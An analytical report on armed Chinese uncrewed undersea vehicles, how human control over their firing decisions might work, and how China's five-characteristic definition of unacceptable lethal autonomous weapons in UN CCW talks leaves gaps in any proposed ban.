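# Human control over armed Chinese uncrewed undersea vehicles and China's stated position on lethal autonomous weapons

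## Undersea vehicles, autonomous weapons and human control

An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with no one aboard that follows a program, a remote operator's commands or both. Suppose a navy arms a large one with torpedoes and sends it to wait outside a strait. On the sixth day, its sonar picks up propeller noise, which onboard software matches to a type of enemy destroyer. Nobody ashore knows about the ship, because radio barely penetrates seawater and the vehicle has stayed submerged to avoid detection. Whether the vehicle fires depends on instructions that people wrote before it sailed.

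The scene is hypothetical, but China's navy is acquiring large UUVs, some of them apparently meant to carry mines or torpedoes. At the same time, China's diplomats tell the United Nations that states should ban the worst autonomous weapons and keep all the others under human control. If a vehicle meets its target while out of contact, that control has to come from limits set beforehand, such as a list of permitted targets, a boundary, or a timer that ends the mission. It is an open question whether such limits amount to human control, by China's definition or anyone else's.

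### The vehicles

Sailors can launch a small UUV over the side of a boat or from a submarine's torpedo tube. An extra-large UUV (XLUUV) is too big for an ordinary submarine to launch or recover, so it usually sails from a pier and makes the whole journey itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) identifies the Orca as the US Navy's XLUUV programme. Boeing, which makes the Orca, advertises months-long missions "with minimal human touch" on its product page, *XLUUV*. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Funds 16 Boeing Orca Drone Submarines*, the Navy plans to fund 16 of them through fiscal year 2031 for jobs that include covert payload delivery, seabed surveillance and mine warfare. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counts at least five XLUUV models that China's navy has put into service or is developing, but this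 figure doesn't show how many vehicles China has.

The legal argument concerns autonomy in attacking, but much of the autonomy in these vehicles is unrelated to weapons. A vehicle that steers around a seamount and manages its own battery for a month is autonomous in the everyday sense, and it may carry sonar but no weapons.

### Remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons

A remote-controlled weapon attacks when a person commands it to over a communications link, and it cannot attack without that link. An automatic weapon reacts in one fixed way to one fixed trigger. A contact mine, for example, explodes when a hull strikes it, whether the hull belongs to a cruiser or a ferry. An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to select an object and attack it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons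 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), covers any system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...".

UN diplomats call this broad family of weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft, characterises them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. States have disagreed over whether to include "identify". At an online consultation described by Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued for including it, partly to exclude century-old contact mines, which do not identify targets and were not the subject of the talks. Austria wanted the word left out. It said that, with "identify" included, only one of five loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) on the chair's list of examples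 would count as autonomous. A narrow definition leaves some weapons outside the rules, and some of the borderline weapons are naval.

The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on its orders. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A photograph of a weapon, or of a submarine on a trailer, therefore shows very little about who or what decides to fire.

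### From detection to attack

Militaries call the sequence that ends in an attack the kill chain. At sea it begins with detection, when a sensor registers a noise or an echo. Identification then determines whether the contact is a whale or a ship, a merchant ship or a warship, and perhaps which type of warship. Selection means choosing that contact as the target, and engagement means releasing the weapon. A homing torpedo then repeats a small version of the chain on its own in the last minutes of its run. The steps are less distinct in software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, told the consultation that identification and selection usually happen in a single process.

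Somewhere in this chain lies engagement authority, meaning the permission to use a weapon against a target and the person or rule that holds it. There are three usual ways to arrange it:

- A person approves each attack. Specialists say that the human is "in the loop".
- The weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. The human is then "on the loop".
- A person sets the conditions beforehand, and the weapon attacks whatever meets them with nobody watching.

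This report calls the last arrangement "delegation before launch". The conditions of the delegation might include a target class, meaning a described category of objects such as a type of warship, or a geofence, meaning a programmed boundary outside which the weapon may not arm or attack.

Approval and supervision both need a working link at the moment of attack, and supervision also needs enough time for the operator to act. The campaign group Human Rights Watch made this point about "kill switches" at the consultation that Varella covered, saying that their usefulness depends on how long the operator has to intervene. The operator of the vehicle outside the strait has no time, because they do not know that anything is happening.

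Under the Pentagon directive, losing contact with a weapon does not automatically make it autonomous. A weapon is merely *semi*-autonomous if it engages individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, and the directive gives a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as an example. A commander who spots a flotilla on satellite imagery and sends a vehicle after it has arguably selected the target, even though the vehicle will be out of contact when it arrives. An order to attack any destroyer that enters the strait looks different, because the commander has described a kind of ship and left the software to find one.

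The line between those two orders can also shift during a mission. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A flotilla could have days to scatter before a slow submersible arrived. The Pentagon may change these categories. President Trump in June 2026 ordered the directive revised within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to a Xinhua dispatch by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

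### What the law of armed conflict asks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with any weapon, autonomous or not. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in the UN talks.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so it may torpedo an enemy frigate but not a civilian ferry. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, which could rule out sinking a minor naval tug while it is alongside a crowded passenger ship. Precaution requires all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as holding fire on a sonar contact until someone has confirmed that it is not a hospital ship.

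Warships are among the easiest targets to distinguish from civilian objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC places them among military objectives "by nature", along with tanks and military radars, and says that autonomous attacks on such objects carry a much lower risk of hitting something civilian. Objects that become targets through use are harder to judge. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers; a merchant ship that takes troops on one voyage and grain on the next would pose the same problem at sea. Ireland has similarly argued that a weapon on the open sea, with few civilians nearby, might need less direct control than one in a city. Human Rights Watch was wary of that reasoning because weapons tend to spread to places their designers did not have in mind. The argument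 is also weaker for a strait full of merchant ships.

Proportionality is harder to satisfy because it depends on what else is near the target. A stored acoustic profile may be enough to recognise a destroyer, but it contains no information about fishing boats nearby when the weapon strikes. Human Rights Watch concludes that the person using the weapon has to weigh civilian harm at the time of the specific attack.

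These duties fall on people. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces a 2020 summary in which an expert group's chair listed, among possible points of agreement, that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". When a vehicle sinks the wrong ship, investigators therefore trace responsibility to whoever designed it, wrote its instructions or sent it out.

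### The CCW and the consensus rule

States discuss these issues mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft texts on LAWS. Any state may take part, even if it has not joined the treaty, as may international organisations and campaign groups. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later counted 30 days of formal meetings on that task between 2024 and 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting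 Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice each of its 128 parties has a veto. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a few states, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and a year earlier 156 states there had backed a resolution urging faster work on LAWS, with the United States and Russia voting against. But a General Assembly resolution cannot add a protocol to the CCW.

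Agreement on a phrase in this forum is weak evidence that states agree on what it requires, because a state that dislikes a sentence can join the consensus and put its own reading on record. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye did so on the last day of the 2026 drafting session, saying it would join the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report required constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

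### Rival phrases for human control

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the states that want strict rules use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes it as enough human oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, especially choosing and attacking targets. How much is enough remains unsettled, which is one reason opponents give for rejecting the concept.

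China proposes banning autonomous weapons that have all five of a set of specified characteristics. For the rest, which it would regulate, its standard is "appropriate" human involvement. According to the Lieber Institute article, this standard is closer to supervision on the loop than to human approval of every attack. The article also describes China as a supporter of "meaningful human control", which shows how easily even specialists blur the terms.

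The GGE's chair proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise between the camps. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC accepted it at the 2025 consultation. Austria and Belgium also accepted it, though both would have preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States argued that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such, that states already read the words in different ways, and that a list of specific legal duties and measures would be clearer. Australia and the UK agreed that no rule requires human control as such, but replied that control is a means of complying with the law. Two American formulas leave out the word "control". At home the United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard it has described as deliberately flexible. In March 2026 it proposed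 "good faith human judgement and care" to the GGE (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), but many delegations thought that too weak.

The dispute extends to single words. In its statement to the group on 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". When the chair presented the finished report about a week later, he used the wording "control and human judgment".

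South Africa distinguished between judgment and control. It described judgment as the higher-level decision about when, how and under what conditions to use a weapon, and control as direct engagement with the weapon throughout the targeting process. By these definitions, a commander who writes careful instructions and launches a UUV has exercised judgment but has no control once the vehicle is out of contact. But Australia counts testing, design and the setting of parameters as control, so the same commander could have exercised both.

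Delegations also disagree about when humans should exercise control. Germany told the 2025 consultation that people will mostly do so before a weapon selects and engages a target. France likewise stressed the earlier phases, with missions limited in time, space and objectives, though it wanted an operator to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability and, where feasible, switch it off. Russia would accept limits on target types, duration and area, but would let each state choose among them. Human Rights Watch held that human control must operate at the time of attack, "not long before". China's term "appropriate" involvement does not by itself specify the timing. If it means supervision on the loop, as the Lieber Institute article suggests, it would also require a communications link that a submerged vehicle may not have.

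## China's armed undersea vehicles and what is known about their control

China's navy publishes almost no specifications for its large UUVs. Outsiders have identified the vehicles from parades, trade-show displays and satellite images, and the strength of the evidence that they carry weapons varies. For some vehicles, an official or the manufacturer has named a weapon or a combat mission. For others, torpedo tubes or a mine bay are visible on the vehicle or a model of it. For the rest, analysts have inferred the weapons from the vehicle's size and shape.

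### Early vehicles and export designs

The navy first showed a large UUV in public, the HSU001, at a Beijing parade in 2019. It has two folding masts, one for cameras and other sensors and one for communications. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it also had side-scanning sonar and a magnetic anomaly detector, which senses how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. That equipment might help it find submarines, but CSET saw no minelaying rails or other weapon fittings. Sullivan reports that Chinese analysts think the HSU001 could carry torpedoes or mines on the outside of its hull, though no hardware for this is visible.

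At the NAVDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2023, an institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC showed an image of an uncrewed undersea vehicle with doors for four torpedo tubes under its nose and a long sonar array down its side. Naval News' *China Reveals New Heavily Armed Extra-Large Uncrewed Submarine* (2023) took the combination to mean that the vehicle was for attacking ships or submarines. The doors are good evidence of what the institute hoped to sell, but they don't show that the Chinese navy has such a vehicle. Naval News advised caution in drawing conclusions about the navy's own projects from an export design.

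The best-documented armed design is the UUV300CB, which the Chinese arms company Poly Technologies displayed in Kuala Lumpur in 2024. *DSA 2024* (Kumar 2024), a report for the defence publisher Janes, described a cutaway model with torpedo tubes, a belly bay for mines or smaller UUVs, and a covered vertical launcher for small missiles. The company also listed minelaying among the vehicle's missions, but a Poly official told Kumar that the vehicle was still in development. Sullivan counts the UUV300 family as part of the navy's programme, though Kumar's report does not show that the navy has bought one.

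The two sources also differ on the vehicle's weight and range. Kumar gives a weight of about 11 tonnes and a range of 350 km at a maximum speed of 12 knots, while Sullivan gives 50 tons and 450 nautical miles (about 830 km) at 5 knots. Both ranges could be right, because a submersible drains its battery much faster at high speed. The weights are harder to reconcile. A cylinder as long as the UUV300CB and 2 metres across displaces about 38 tonnes of seawater, so Sullivan's figure looks high, and Kumar's probably excludes the water that floods parts of the hull when the vehicle dives.

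Poly's package includes a control post the size of a 40-foot shipping container, a smaller shore station, and satellite and ultra-high-frequency radio. The buyer's operators could presumably direct the vehicle whenever its antenna was above water. Kumar does not report whether they would have to approve a shot.

### The parade of September 2025

China showed two much larger types of vehicle, the HSU100 and the AJX002, at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. The online magazine Domino Theory's *Are China's New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare* counted two HSU100s and four AJX002s. Sullivan gives at least three HSU100s and five AJX002s, and calls all eight operational. Before the parade, Covert Shores' *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme* had identified five AJX002s and suggested that one was a reserve, which may explain part of the difference. Appearing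 on a trailer in the parade does not show that a vehicle is ready for a combat patrol.

The HSU100 has sonar along its flanks, two masts with sensors, and no visible weapon. Sullivan treats it as an unarmed reconnaissance vehicle, although the summary table in Sullivan's survey also lists anti-submarine warfare among its missions.

The AJX002 is the vehicle analysts most often call a minelayer, and the label has a basis in official Chinese wording. The state news agency Xinhua (2025) listed the parade formation's equipment as new uncrewed undersea vehicles, uncrewed boats and uncrewed mine-laying systems (无人布雷系统). It said the formation was capable of covert laying for blockade, autonomous detection and identification, and networked group attack. China Daily's *March-past of China's V-Day parade begins with flag-guarding echelon* (2025) carried an English version of the list. *China showcases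 Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, used similar language, including the phrase "independent target identification".

None of these texts names the AJX002, so the match depends on elimination. The HSU100 fits the entry for undersea vehicles and the boats have their own entry, which leaves the AJX002 as the mine-laying system. This is a strong inference, though Naval News' *Chinese Military Parade Details New Naval Missiles, Drones* (2025) complicates it slightly by describing the parade's two drone boats as mine-warfare craft too. Sullivan also cites a January 2026 article on a People's Daily platform that names the AJX002 and describes its role as laying mines covertly and autonomously. The article is a commentary on Chinese uncrewed equipment, so it carries less weight than a statement by the navy.

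The official list of abilities covers the whole formation, so "autonomous identification" need not apply to the AJX002, and the vehicle's hardware suggests that it does not. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* reports that the only visible sensor is a small obstacle-avoidance sonar in the nose, which would be little use for finding an enemy ship. A small dome on the back is probably an antenna that works only at the surface. The vehicle cannot hover, and its turning circle probably has a radius of hundreds of metres. Naval News concludes that the AJX002 is a basic transport and that "its payload is the intelligent weapon". The site also infers that it carries deep-water mines, which release a rocket or a torpedo at a passing target, because such a clumsy vehicle would struggle inside a harbour.

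The kind of mine is still uncertain. Before the parade, Covert Shores wrote that the AJX002 was "almost certainly" armed, but suggested that it might itself be a mine with a torpedo inside or have room for a cruise missile.

If the AJX002 does carry such mines, a human needs to be responsible for two separate decisions. The first is whether to release the mines at a particular place, and China has not disclosed whether the vehicle needs a final order before it lays them. The second is whether a passing ship matches a mine's settings. The mine determines this automatically, possibly long after the vehicle has left, and the law on mines applies.

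### Uncrewed submarines and their motherships

China has since been testing much larger vehicles. Sutton (2026), in *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership*, describes two types, 35 and 45 metres long, that observers have seen being tested off Hainan, and calls them full-size uncrewed submarines. Sullivan found little or no indication that these are armed, although CSSC has published models with torpedoes, mines and smaller drones.

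In September 2026 Sutton reported that a ship under construction in Shanghai appears to be a mothership for these vehicles. Satellite images show a large hangar, probably big enough for four of them, and a cradle that the crew can lower beneath the hull on 12 vertical arms. Sutton found civilian explanations unconvincing because of the hangar. A month later Rogoway (2026), in *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges*, reported a scaled-down version by a Guangzhou shipyard. Neither ship proves that the vehicles are armed, and Sutton writes that how China will use them "remains to be seen". A mothership could still affect human control. If its crew can service and launch the vehicles near their patrol area, it could presumably also update their instructions there, days later than if they were launched from a pier in China.

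Much of this analysis comes from Sutton, who runs Covert Shores and wrote the Naval News assessment of the AJX002. Sullivan cites Sutton's work throughout, so when these sources agree, they are often reporting one reading of the same image. Sullivan concludes that China leads the world in arming UUVs at scale. Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* says only that China is "expected" to arm its XLUUVs with torpedoes sooner than its competitors.

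| Vehicle | Approximate size | Range and speed | Apparent weapons | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSU001 | 5 m long, 1.5 m wide | No figures | None visible | Inference by Chinese analysts, via Sullivan |
| CSSC export design (2023) | No figures; similar in design to Boeing's Orca | No figures | Four torpedo tubes | Visible in the maker's image |
| UUV300CB | 11.8 m long, 2 m wide | 350 km, 12 knots (Kumar); 450 nautical miles at 5 knots (Sullivan) | Mines, torpedoes, small missiles | Maker states minelaying; fittings for all three visible on its model |
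| HSU100 | 15 m long, 3 m wide (Sullivan) | No figures | None visible | No firm claim of armament |
| AJX002 | 18–20 m long, 1–1.5 m wide | About 1,000 nautical miles, an estimate that assumes batteries fill half the hull; no speed | Mines | Official text describes a mine-laying system; match to this vehicle and type of mine inferred |
| Uncrewed submarines | 35 m and 45 m long (Sutton) | 3,000 nautical miles submerged, 10,000 surfaced, by CSSC's account | Torpedoes, mines, smaller drones | Shown on the builder's models; not seen on the vehicles |

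### What naval researchers have written about firing

Chinese technical journals contain more about the decision to fire than official statements do. The most direct discussion is in *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023), from the navy's Submarine Academy in Qingdao. The paper says that UUVs commonly use either semi-autonomous weapon control, with a commander in the loop, or autonomous control, with a commander on the loop.

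The article says that in either mode people have "very limited" control over the launch compared with a submarine's crew. It calls handing this authority to an autonomous weapon "a very serious matter" and says designers must make sure that the machine's decisions are accurate and trustworthy. It sets out no legal test and does not ask that a person approve every shot. The passage may not be about Chinese vehicles, since the article's earlier examples of military UUVs include Boeing's Orca.

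The article also sketches three missions, which show where an order might come from:

- Off an enemy port, scout UUVs watch for departing submarines and report to a command UUV or a shore headquarters. The attacking vehicles act on instructions that reach them by underwater sound, or by satellite if they surface discreetly.
- In an ambush, a mother submarine leaves several UUVs along a channel that the enemy is likely to use. They wait or search, surfacing at intervals to fix their position and collect orders. A vehicle that finds a target can attack on command or guide other forces to it.
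- Near China's own coast, UUVs patrol alongside fixed listening devices on the seabed and attack or delay intruders. The authors mention no order to fire in this case.

These missions are evidence against part of Naval News' 2023 analysis of the torpedo-armed export design. Naval News argued that people cannot realistically control such a vehicle under water, so the decision to fire has to be automated. A vehicle that surfaces can receive permission to fire, if the navy will accept the delay and the risk of detection. But in the first mission the permission could come from a command UUV, and the paper describing the missions does not explain whether that vehicle's instructions come from a person.

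Even if a human orders the attack, software might make most of the decisions in it. Ma and colleagues say that an armed UUV has to make its torpedo-attack decisions by itself. Communications are too poor for an operator to adjust the vehicle's approach as the target moves, so software would choose the course, the firing position and the moment of release. They also say that current technology rules out wire-guided torpedoes, which a submarine's crew can steer through the wire after launch. They instead recommend torpedoes that home on sound by themselves, fired in pairs to improve the chance of a hit.

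The authors make one point in favour of the uncrewed vehicle. A submarine crew that finds an enemy close by may have to shoot quickly to survive, with only a rough estimate of what the target is and where it is going. A UUV has no crew to protect, so the authors expect it to attack deliberately, with time to establish the target's type and movements. But having no crew at risk also encourages boldness, and the authors suggest that a UUV could follow a target and fire from close range.

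*Discussion on the Requirements and Methods of Intelligent Decision-Making in Torpedo Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2024) may draw on knowledge of current military work, but it only proposes a method. Christopher Sharman of the US Naval War College, introducing the English translation, noted that the posts the researchers hold suggest familiarity with the military's latest UUV research. They propose training software on simulated battles and a small amount of trial data, then letting it keep learning during use. They also conceded that machine learning was not yet good enough at logical reasoning for practical engineering. The manuscript dates from January 2022, so that assessment is old by the standards of AI.

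Related studies address narrower problems. In *Data-driven Autonomous Decision-making Method for the Effective Position of AUV Torpedo Attacks* (2022), Guo, Ma and colleagues simulated attacks on surface ships and trained software to classify firing positions as good or bad, based on whether a torpedo fired from there was likely enough to detect its target. The software reached decisions much faster than older methods. *Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (2025), by Cao, Shi and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University, describes a simulation of a whole anti-submarine attack in which the user supplies the positions of both sides. Success at these tasks would make a UUV better at hitting an enemy but would not establish that it can tell an enemy from anyone else.

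Chinese institutions are working on recognition too. CSET found research on libraries of undersea signatures, which are stored profiles that software can compare with a contact, and military contracts for using deep learning to identify targets. It judged in 2021 that such systems could not reliably detect undersea targets, let alone fight them. The technology has advanced since then, but *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026) still treats autonomous control where sensing and communications are poor as a key problem.

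### The Harbin trial

The only public account of a Chinese UUV completing an attack by itself concerns a 2010 test. The South China Morning Post brought it to a wide audience in 2021 with *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*, which summarised a paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University. The university's journal had just published the paper after a military-funded project was partially declassified.

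The newspaper reported that the team released the vehicle off Fujian province, apparently in or near the Taiwan Strait, and had it patrol a preset route about 10 metres down. They placed a mock submarine elsewhere to imitate the noise of a real one. When the vehicle's sonar detected the noise, it switched to a combat mode and circled in a hexagonal pattern, pointing its sonar at various sources of noise while software tried to filter out the background and identify the target. It then hit the mock submarine with a torpedo that carried no explosive charge. The researchers described this as China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment".

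Later coverage, such as TWZ's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago*, repeated the newspaper's report without independently confirming it. If the report is accurate, a Chinese team had automated the sequence from detection to launch by 2010 and made it work at least once. The researchers chose the waters and supplied a target that sounded like a submarine. The newspaper does not report how many attempts they made, or whether they checked that the vehicle would not fire near a merchant ship or a friendly submarine.

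The trial also reveals little about the vehicles in the 2025 parade. According to TWZ, nobody has released details of the UUV that the team used, so it has no known link to a weapon in service. The research team's decision to remove people from a test also does not show whether naval commanders would remove them from a war patrol.

### Central command and authority given beforehand

CSBA, a Washington think tank, finds that strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) want machines to act more independently but also want senior commanders to have more control over operations. They hope AI will greatly improve centralised decision-making, for example by turning sensor data into sets of targets for commanders. They also expect autonomous systems to gradually replace people on the front line.

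An article in the navy's official newspaper, *People's Navy*, argues explicitly for letting intelligent systems act without contact. In *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024), translated by the US Naval War College, Zhao and Su write that these systems can scout, identify, decide and act "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand". This comes close to explicitly describing delegation before launch. Zhao and Su argue that valuable targets appear suddenly and briefly, and that a machine that decides for itself avoids the delay of consulting a distant headquarters.

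But Zhao and Su were explaining uncrewed warfare in general to naval personnel, and their article is not doctrine on UUVs. It is also unreliable in places. It presents a palm-sized "Killer Bee" attack robot, displayed at a CCW meeting in November 2017, as a real weapon, but the description closely matches the drone in *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners for a ban screened at that meeting. Zhang Long, another contributor to the newspaper's series, expected new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", but maintained that soldiers and ordinary people would still determine the outcome of a war.

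Centralised command and autonomous weapons may be more compatible than they seem. The captain of a submerged submarine has to use personal judgment when orders do not fit the situation, whereas an uncrewed vehicle with fixed instructions applies the rules headquarters wrote. A commander who distrusts subordinates' initiative might therefore prefer the uncrewed vehicle. This is an interpretation, and none of these writers makes the argument. It would also be weaker for the software that Ma and colleagues propose, because a system that keeps learning at sea could depart from what headquarters approved.

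### Unpublished rules and legal reviews

No public document gives the rules of engagement for any of these vehicles. Such rules would specify when a vehicle may attack and who can authorise it. They might also specify whether a UUV that surfaces for orders and receives none must hold fire or may still attack under its earlier permission. Navies commonly keep these rules secret, so China's silence is not unusual. Without the rules, readers cannot tell from the Submarine Academy's article who would make the decision in an actual operation.

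China also publishes little about its legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use, but not to publish the result. A thorough review of a vehicle like the AJX002 would have to examine the mines, the software that determines where to release them, and the orders the navy expects to give. Outsiders do not know whether China has done such a review, or whether its lawyers would treat the vehicle as part of the weapon or only as its carrier.

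## China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon

China discloses more about its diplomatic position than about its rules of engagement. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE, gives its most detailed public account of which autonomous weapons states should ban. The paper is three pages long, and the UN issued it in English only, so readers can't check an ambiguous phrase against an official Chinese version.

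China wants the talks to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". That excludes a reconnaissance drone, however independently it flies, because in China's view autonomy raises humanitarian concerns only when it plays a part in the "killing chain". It asks states to sort autonomous weapons into two categories, prohibiting the "unacceptable" ones and regulating the "acceptable" ones.

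### The five characteristics

Paragraph 11 gives the basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. Lethality, meaning a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. Autonomy, meaning the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination, meaning that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. Indiscriminate killing, meaning that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
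5. Evolution, meaning that the device learns from its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The lethality criterion excludes unarmed vehicles, but China does not explain what a sufficient payload must be able to do. A torpedo is designed to break a hull, but it also kills the people inside. In a collection of national views published by the United Nations in 2024, Costa Rica endorsed the ICRC's position that lethality depends on how a weapon is used, not on its design. The GGE's chair tried to settle the matter in September 2025 by proposing that a weapon should not escape the definition merely because it could be used without killing anyone. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China among the states that insisted at that session on keeping the word "lethal".

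Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under China's definition depends on what counts as a "task". If the task is a whole mission, a single course correction from shore on the second day would be human intervention, and the weapon would not count as autonomous even if it later chose and attacked a ship by itself. If the task is a single attack, only intervention between detection and impact matters. China has not chosen between these readings. It also leaves unclear whether instructions written before launch are part of "executing" the task, though the word suggests they are not.

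The Pentagon's definition is much easier to meet because it covers only how a weapon selects and engages targets, so a weapon could be autonomous under that definition but not under China's. China accepts that its own wording needs improvement, and in paragraph 12 it encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

The termination test is unhelpfully narrow because a weapon meets it only if there is "no way" to terminate its operation. A self-destruct timer would arguably take a weapon outside the test, even if no person could trigger the timer. China does not address a stop command that exists but cannot reach the weapon. The weapon's designers could cite the command as a way to end the operation, while its operators might have no way to end it for hours or days.

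China's definition treats a weapon as indiscriminate only if it kills "regardless of" targets. A weapon that checks for a warship's propeller noise before firing does not meet this test, even if it often mistakes ferries for warships. The test therefore does not cover weapons that distinguish between targets badly. IHL already forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective, so this part of the definition adds little to existing law.

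The evolution criterion does not cover software that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, because such software does not learn from its surroundings during use. It may still behave in ways that surprise them. Software that does learn during use meets the criterion only if the result exceeds human expectations, and China does not specify whose expectations or how to measure the excess. A navy that wants its software to improve on patrol, as the Submarine Academy researchers proposed, could therefore argue that it expected the improvement.

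### How one missing characteristic defeats the ban

In paragraph 12, China proposes that states "work to reach a legal instrument" prohibiting weapons that have "all of the five characteristics". In logical terms, the conditions are joined by "and". If any of them is false, the proposed ban does not apply, as these hypothetical weapons show:

| Hypothetical weapon | Lethal | No human control during task | Cannot be terminated | Indiscriminate | Evolves beyond expectations | Ban applies |
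|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has every characteristic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carries no lethal payload | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Receives one course correction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks only one type of warship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Runs software fixed before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

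Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and the ban covers only the one in which all five are met. The hardest exclusion to defend is the weapon in the last row. It operates without human control, cannot be stopped, and kills indiscriminately, but the ban would not cover it because its software does not learn. Using it would still violate IHL, but the new treaty would add no further prohibition.

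In paragraph 11, China introduces its list of conditions with the words "include but not limited to". That phrase usually widens a legal rule, but it has the opposite effect when a weapon has to meet every condition on the list. If states added a sixth condition, such as the weapon being able to copy itself, the ban would cover fewer weapons. China may instead mean that a weapon can be unacceptable for a reason that isn't on the list, in which case the ban could grow, but it has not named any such reason.

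Read strictly, paragraph 12 establishes only that all five characteristics together would justify a ban, since China does not say that four would be too few. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum who wrote the Lieber Institute article, nonetheless treats all five as required. That is the natural reading, because China singles out no other group of weapons for prohibition.

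### The acceptable category and the gap

Under paragraph 13, an acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy" but is "always under human control". China defines this control to mean that people can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and can suspend it "at any time", and that the weapon complies with the IHL principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

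None of this requires a person to approve each attack, so a supervised weapon could be acceptable. But people must be able to suspend it "at any time", with no exception for jamming, distance or radio silence. The words "by human beings" seem to exclude suspension by a timer, so a self-destruct timer might exempt a weapon from the ban without making it acceptable.

A weapon can therefore fall into neither category. An example would be one that attacks only one type of warship, runs fixed software and has no receiver for a recall order. The ban doesn't apply to it because it discriminates between targets and does not evolve, but it isn't acceptable either because nobody can suspend it after launch.

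A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which makes 16 combinations. The ban covers only the combination with all four. An acceptable weapon has to be controllable, stoppable and discriminating, which leaves at most two combinations, and probably only one, because a weapon that outgrows human expectations is hard to call reliable. At least 13 combinations therefore fall in the gap between unacceptable and acceptable. Many of them describe machines that nobody would build, so the count doesn't show how many real weapons fall in the gap, but the warship hunter with no receiver is a plausible example.

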